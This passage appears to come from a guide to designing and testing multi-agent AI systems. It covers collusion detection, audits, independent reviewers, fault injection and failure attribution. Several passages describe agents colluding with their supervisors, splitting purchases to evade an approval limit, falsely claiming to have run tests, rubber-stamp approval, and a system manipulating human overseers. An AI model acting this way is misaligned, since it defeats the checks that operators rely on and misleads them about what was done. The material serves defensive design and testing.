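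**Rotation** comes from human organisations, where agencies move inspectors around so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists it among measures that designers could adapt. Cahyono's replacements are the nearest test, and they suggest that an agent moved without clearing its memory carries the habit to a new partner. Clearing memory is much easier for agents than for people. A supervisor that starts each review with a fresh context doesn't remember earlier favours, although it can still learn to be lenient within one long review.

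**Random audits** seem not to have been tested directly with workers and supervisors. Cahyono's penalty applied to every improper acceptance, so its results are weak evidence about occasional checks. Random audits are more likely to catch repeated fraud than a single false payment. If the shop audits 5 percent of payments and an audit always finds a false one, it has about a 79 percent chance of discovering a scheme with 30 false payments, but only a 5 percent chance of discovering a single large one. The shop should therefore check every large payment.

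Automatic detectors could help auditors decide where to look, but current ones are weak. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested one that looks for signs of collusion in the models' internal states. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1 percent of harmless cases, it caught 45 percent of attempts. The best detector based on the agents' public positions caught only 5 percent, partly because in 57 percent of attempts no colluding agent argued openly for the group's aim before the vote. The study also included agents that refused an instruction to collude. Without them, a detector could score well just by recognising the instruction. If one interaction in a thousand involves collusion, only about 4 percent of the internal-state detector's alarms would be correct, so it could help choose cases for an audit but shouldn't trigger penalties by itself.

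**Rewards for reporting** collusion are based mainly on experience with human cartels. The truck maker MAN reported a European price-fixing cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose similar terms for agents, with immunity for the first to report and less leniency for those that report later. Suppose collusion earns each agent 10 points but carries a 20 percent chance of a 30-point penalty. An agent that stays silent gets 10 − 6 = 4 points on average, so it would do better to report in return for immunity and a 5-point reward.

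This proposal could go wrong, because an agent that earns points for reports has a reason to make false ones. The reward should therefore depend on evidence in a log that agents can't edit. Cahyono's results also suggest that some models would keep colluding even after it became the lower-scoring choice. Idowu and colleagues point out that an operator can easily restart a penalised agent under a new name. The penalty therefore has to follow the operator or the model.

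**Human checks** bring in someone who doesn't share the agents' model, memory or score. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people doing the checking. None of these experiments tested a human check on two colluding agents, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It makes sense for people to check only irreversible actions and a small random sample of the rest, using the original records rather than the agents' summaries.

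### The value of independent reviewers

Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, from market rules to human oversight, because no single layer will be enough. They say the layers protect well if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

Suppose three reviewers check a payment, any one of them can block it, and each has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. They might be colluding with the worker, or someone might have tampered with their instructions. If these risks are independent, all three fail together with probability

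$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or once in a thousand cases. Now suppose a fifth of each reviewer's risk comes from a cause that affects all of them, such as a flaw in the model they share. This common cause occurs with probability 0.02. The rest of the risk is independent. For each reviewer's total to remain 0.1, the chance $q$ of a separate failure when the common cause is absent must satisfy

$$0.02 + 0.98q = 0.1$$

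so $q$ is about 0.082. All three then fail with probability

$$0.02 + 0.98q^3 \approx 0.0205$$

The risk is about 20 times higher than with independent reviewers, even though each reviewer is no less reliable, and adding more reviewers hardly reduces it.

| Reviewers | All fail, independent risks | All fail, a fifth of the risk in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
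| 10 | One in ten billion | 2.0% |

Adding a second reviewer removes most of the risk that adding reviewers can remove. After that, the shop gains more by reducing what the reviewers have in common than by adding more of them. If only a twentieth of the risk were shared, three reviewers would all fail about 0.6 percent of the time, much less often than ten reviewers with a fifth of the risk shared.

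The figure of one fifth is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable figure for a real team of agents. A designer can still list the causes that the reviewers are likely to share, including the model, the prompt, the source of the facts, the memory and any agent that can instruct all of them. One reviewer could run on a different model, and a second could be a program that compares the invoice with the order and delivery records. For large payments, the third could be a person.

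The calculation also depends on each reviewer's power to block the payment. If a majority decides, two compromised reviewers are enough to approve it. The chance of a bad approval is then 2.8 percent if the reviewers' risks are independent and about 3.9 percent if a fifth of the risk is shared. Majority voting makes sense when false refusals are expensive, but for payments that the shop can't recover, a single refusal should stop the payment until someone has looked into it.

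## Testing the system and finding which role failed

The only way to learn how often a particular supervisor misses errors, and how often other reviewers miss the same ones, is to test the system with the models, prompts and tools it will actually use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by the Gradient Institute in Australia, recommends four stages: simplified simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full use with monitoring. According to the paper, the extra oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less. Most of the tests below belong in the first two stages because they involve breaking something on purpose.

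### What tests of single agents miss

The Gradient Institute's report describes six ways in which agents that work well alone can fail together. Its examples are invented, so they illustrate how each failure happens but not how common it is.

| Failure | Example | Why a test of one agent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and other agents buy materials and book trucks to match | It looks like one wrong number in one forecast |
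| Miscommunication | A grid agent calls a substation "stable", meaning safe but fragile, and a publicity agent announces that power is back to normal | Each agent uses the word correctly in its own field |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud checkers built on one model all miss the same new scheme | The overlap appears only when someone compares their misses |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents adopts the first speaker's one-sided marketing plan | A single agent has nobody to agree with |
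| Poor model of other agents | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250 percent | Each decision makes sense by itself |
| Mixed motives | An inventory agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid a $10,000 approval limit | Every purchase is within the limit |

Testing gets harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the shop's payment agent starts dealing with a supplier's billing agent, the shop can no longer inspect or reset the whole system. It has to test with stand-ins for the supplier's agent, including one that behaves badly, and the results may not hold if the real agent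 behaves differently.

### Compare the team with one agent

The first test compares the team with the single-agent baseline. Suppose the shop has 100 past software changes with known correct results. The team completes 70 of them, and a single agent with the same number of tokens completes 62. Both complete 53, so the team alone succeeds on 17 and the single agent alone on nine. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 17 percent of the time, so the eight-point lead is not yet a good reason to keep the team.

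The shop should also save the results from launch as a baseline, so that it can notice if the system gets worse.

### Remove one role at a time

Next, the designer tests the team with one role removed at a time, restoring each role before removing the next. Published experiments of this kind often removed an agent's work along with its role, so the shop should also test a version in which another agent does that work. If the results match the full team's, the separate agent is probably unnecessary for quality. When testing a safety agent, the shop has to count harmful actions, because the success rate may well rise when that agent is removed.

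Removing roles one at a time can make two overlapping checks look useless. If the supervisor and a set of automatic tests catch the same 80 percent of errors, removing either one lets no additional errors through, but removing both lets every error through. The designer should therefore also test the system with pairs of checks removed.

### Plant known errors

Testers can measure how many errors the supervisor catches by putting errors into finished work and counting how many the supervisor reports. They also need to include work without errors, because otherwise a supervisor that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

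Suppose the supervisor catches 80 of 100 planted errors. A different hundred would give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of errors, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.8$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent. In the earlier example of a job with ten subtasks and a 5 percent error rate on each, that range corresponds to a failure rate of anywhere between 6.5 and 13.5 percent. Narrowing the interval to about four points either side would take around 400 errors. They also need to be different errors, because the formula assumes independence and 100 versions of one mistake are closer to a single test.

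Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A person usually plants an error by altering correct work, so the error can be inconsistent with the text around it. A real error was plausible enough for the worker to miss, and a supervisor on a similar model may miss it for the same reason. Planting mistakes that the shop's own workers have made before should reduce this difference.

People can also estimate what share of real errors the supervisor catches by inspecting a random sample of the work it approved. Suppose the supervisor reviews 1,000 results, correctly rejects 40, wrongly rejects 10 and approves 950. People inspect 190 of the approved results and find four errors, which suggests about 20 among all 950. The supervisor would then have caught 40 of about 60 real errors, or 67 percent. But with only four errors found, the Wilson interval for the sample allows a catch rate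 from 44 to 84 percent. The shop would need to inspect more work before it could conclude that the planted errors were easier to catch.

### Replace one agent with a faulty one

The designer can then replace one agent at a time with a version that has a known fault, to see whether the rest of the system still works.

| Faulty agent | Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Leaves a requirement out of a brief | The supervisor compares the work with the original request and returns it |
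| Worker agent | Claims to have run tests that it skipped | Software runs the tests again |
| Quality supervisor | Approves everything | Random human checks find the errors |
| Quality supervisor | Rejects everything | The retry limit ends the loop and a person takes over |
| Safety agent | Stops responding | Irreversible actions wait |

The main measures are the share of faulty results that reach the final product and the number of steps before something stops them. The faulty agent should be articulate and confident, because confident mistakes are one way that false agreement starts, according to the Gradient Institute's report.

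Different team structures may need to be tested with different faults. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which teams had to estimate probabilities. Agents that criticised one another's views abandoned a correct minority view. When agents worked in sequence, later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. A team that sought consensus settled near the midpoint between its members' views. These are single cases without a deliberately faulty agent, so they can't establish which structure is most robust, but they do suggest what to test. For a team that debates, the designer could give two of three agents the same false evidence and see whether the third holds its position. For a sequence, it is enough to have one early agent pass on a well-written report with no substance.

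To test a main agent that consults subagents, the designer can make one subagent give an unsafe answer. The main agent's own check isn't enough protection, since in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* checking only roughly halved how often the main agent adopted such answers.

### Test whole workflows

A team can do something forbidden even if every agent stays within its permissions. Suppose no agent at the shop is allowed to read customer records. A worker writes a test, a separate program runs it on the billing database, and the error report includes a customer's address. The worker can read the report, so it now has the address. A check of only the worker's permissions would find nothing wrong.

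The tester should therefore start with the list of harmful outcomes that the designer drew up when splitting permissions, run complete jobs, and inspect the results. For money, the tester can add up all payments over a period, which would catch the $9,999 orders. For private data, the tester can create a fictional customer with a unique name, then search for that name in every file, message and log that the agents can read.

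Normal jobs may never produce the dangerous combination, so the Gradient Institute's report suggests adding contradictory goals, missing information, broken tools and tight deadlines to the tests. It also recommends that testers be independent of the developers, who are under pressure to deliver on time, or at least be rewarded for finding real faults.

### Repeat the runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same team of agents can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. An average success rate may not show the difference between the two.

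Suppose a team succeeds in 90 percent of runs. If every run has the same independent chance of success, the team will complete a given task five times in a row only 59 percent of the time. But if the team always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, it will complete 90 percent of the tasks five times in a row. Retrying a failed task can work only in the first case. The tester has to run each task several times to tell the two cases apart.

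Teams that learn how to organise themselves need repeated training runs as well. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports results over three runs because such teams can settle on different patterns of collaboration. Small changes in a prompt can also alter a team's behaviour, so it is worth repeating some runs with reworded instructions, and rerunning the tests whenever the model changes.

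The Gradient Institute's report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and real use. The size of that factor is a matter of judgement, and the method doesn't work if the simulation had no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. It is safer to multiply the upper end of the Wilson interval, because a test with no failures in 50 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent.

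### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

After these tests, the designer will have a collection of failed runs to sort. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **System design issues** include agents that disobey their task or role, and teams with no clear condition for stopping.
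- **Inter-agent misalignment** includes agents that ignore one another's input, restart a conversation or drift away from the task.
- **Task verification** covers checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong.

Cemri and colleagues developed the taxonomy from 150 traces, or records of runs, with the help of expert human annotators. The annotators' agreement, measured by $\kappa$, was 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The full dataset contains more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. The researchers also built and validated a model-based annotator, which makes labelling on that scale practical, but any mistakes the model makes will appear in the larger dataset.

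Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32.3 percent of the failures, and the other two groups account for about two-thirds. The individual modes include disobeying the task specification (11.8 percent), wrongly approving a result (9.1 percent), drifting from the task (7.4 percent), stopping too early (6.2 percent) and withholding information (only 0.8 percent). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports these percentages for its own agents, but they match the original figures so closely that they shouldn't count as a replication.

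The same paper also compared failed and successful runs with three newer models to find which failures matter. Incorrect verification was the clearest difference between failed and successful runs for all three. It appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83 and 43 percent with Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Still, incorrect verification is weak evidence about any single run. If half of all GPT-OSS-120B runs fail, a run with incorrect verification has about a 65 percent chance of being a failure, up from 50 percent without that information.

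Cemri and colleagues also used MAST to guide improvements in two case studies. They concluded that the failures they identified would need more complex solutions. MAST is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for choosing a fix.

The MAST taxonomy also needs changes for agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) drops three failure modes that assume a shared process, including step repetition and the loss of conversation history. Other failures, such as not asking for clarification, get worse. Teams with different owners also have failures with no equivalent in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

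### Finding the responsible agent

Sorting a failure into a category doesn't identify the agent that caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could identify that agent. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, and three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each failure. The labelling took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels.

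GPT-4o then read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, and by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over automatically generated and hand-built systems, and over runs with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
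| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the faulty step was less than three percentage points better than guessing. The best method for finding the responsible agent was worse than guessing at finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a judge can name the right agent but blame the wrong action, because an agent may act many times in one run.

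Accuracy was lower in longer logs, and exact-step accuracy was close to zero in logs of 93 to 130 steps. Finding the mistake's approximate location was easier. On the hand-built system, reading the whole log located the mistake to within five steps 43 percent of the time, which could save a person a lot of reading. Combining two methods raised exact-step accuracy on that system to 12.3 percent, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

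Zhang and colleagues found the results more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web browser agent as the most frequent cause of failures in the hand-built system. This is encouraging, but it covers only one system, and a method that simply blamed the busiest agent might also have been right.

These figures are from 2025, when OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, then strong reasoning models, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o. Current models are much more capable, but a designer who wants to use one as a judge should first test it on failures with known causes. Even then, one judge may not be enough. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that different models disagreed about the cause of the same failure.

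Asking the agents themselves is no substitute. An agent's account of its reasoning may be plausible without reflecting how it actually reached its decision.

### Tracing one failure at the shop

Suppose the shop asked for a page with all of a customer's old invoices, but the released page shows only last year's. The log contains these steps:

| Step | Agent or software | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Planning agent | Writes "last year's invoices" in the brief |
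| 5 | Worker agent | Builds the page that the brief describes |
| 9 | Quality supervisor | Compares the page with the brief and approves it |
| 11 | Safety agent | Finds nothing harmful and gives permission |
| 12 | Policy gate | Finds both approvals and releases the page |

Researchers define the responsible step differently, and here the definition determines which agent is blamed. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. That is step 2, so the planning agent is responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. After step 2, the supervisor could still have caught the mistake. Once it approves the page at step 9, neither the safety agent nor the gate checks for missing invoices, so under this definition the supervisor is responsible.

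A designer should use both definitions because they lead to different repairs. One is to improve the planning agent's instructions, and the other is to give the supervisor the original request as well as the brief.

The shop can test the repairs by replaying the run. It first restarts the job ten times from just before step 2 with nothing changed, and the planning agent makes the same mistake three times, so the mistake recurs but not in every run. The shop then restarts the job ten times from after step 2 with a corrected brief, and nine runs produce the right page. Finally, it keeps the faulty brief but shows the supervisor the original request, and the supervisor sends the page back in eight runs out of ten.

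Giving the supervisor the request is the better first repair because the supervisor can then catch other planning mistakes too. If the planning agent makes this mistake 30 percent of the time and the supervisor misses it 20 percent of the time, the faulty page will get through in about 6 percent of jobs instead of 30 percent. Ten runs are too few for precise rates, so the shop should repeat the test with more runs. It should also test the new supervisor on correct pages, in case the extra information makes it reject them.
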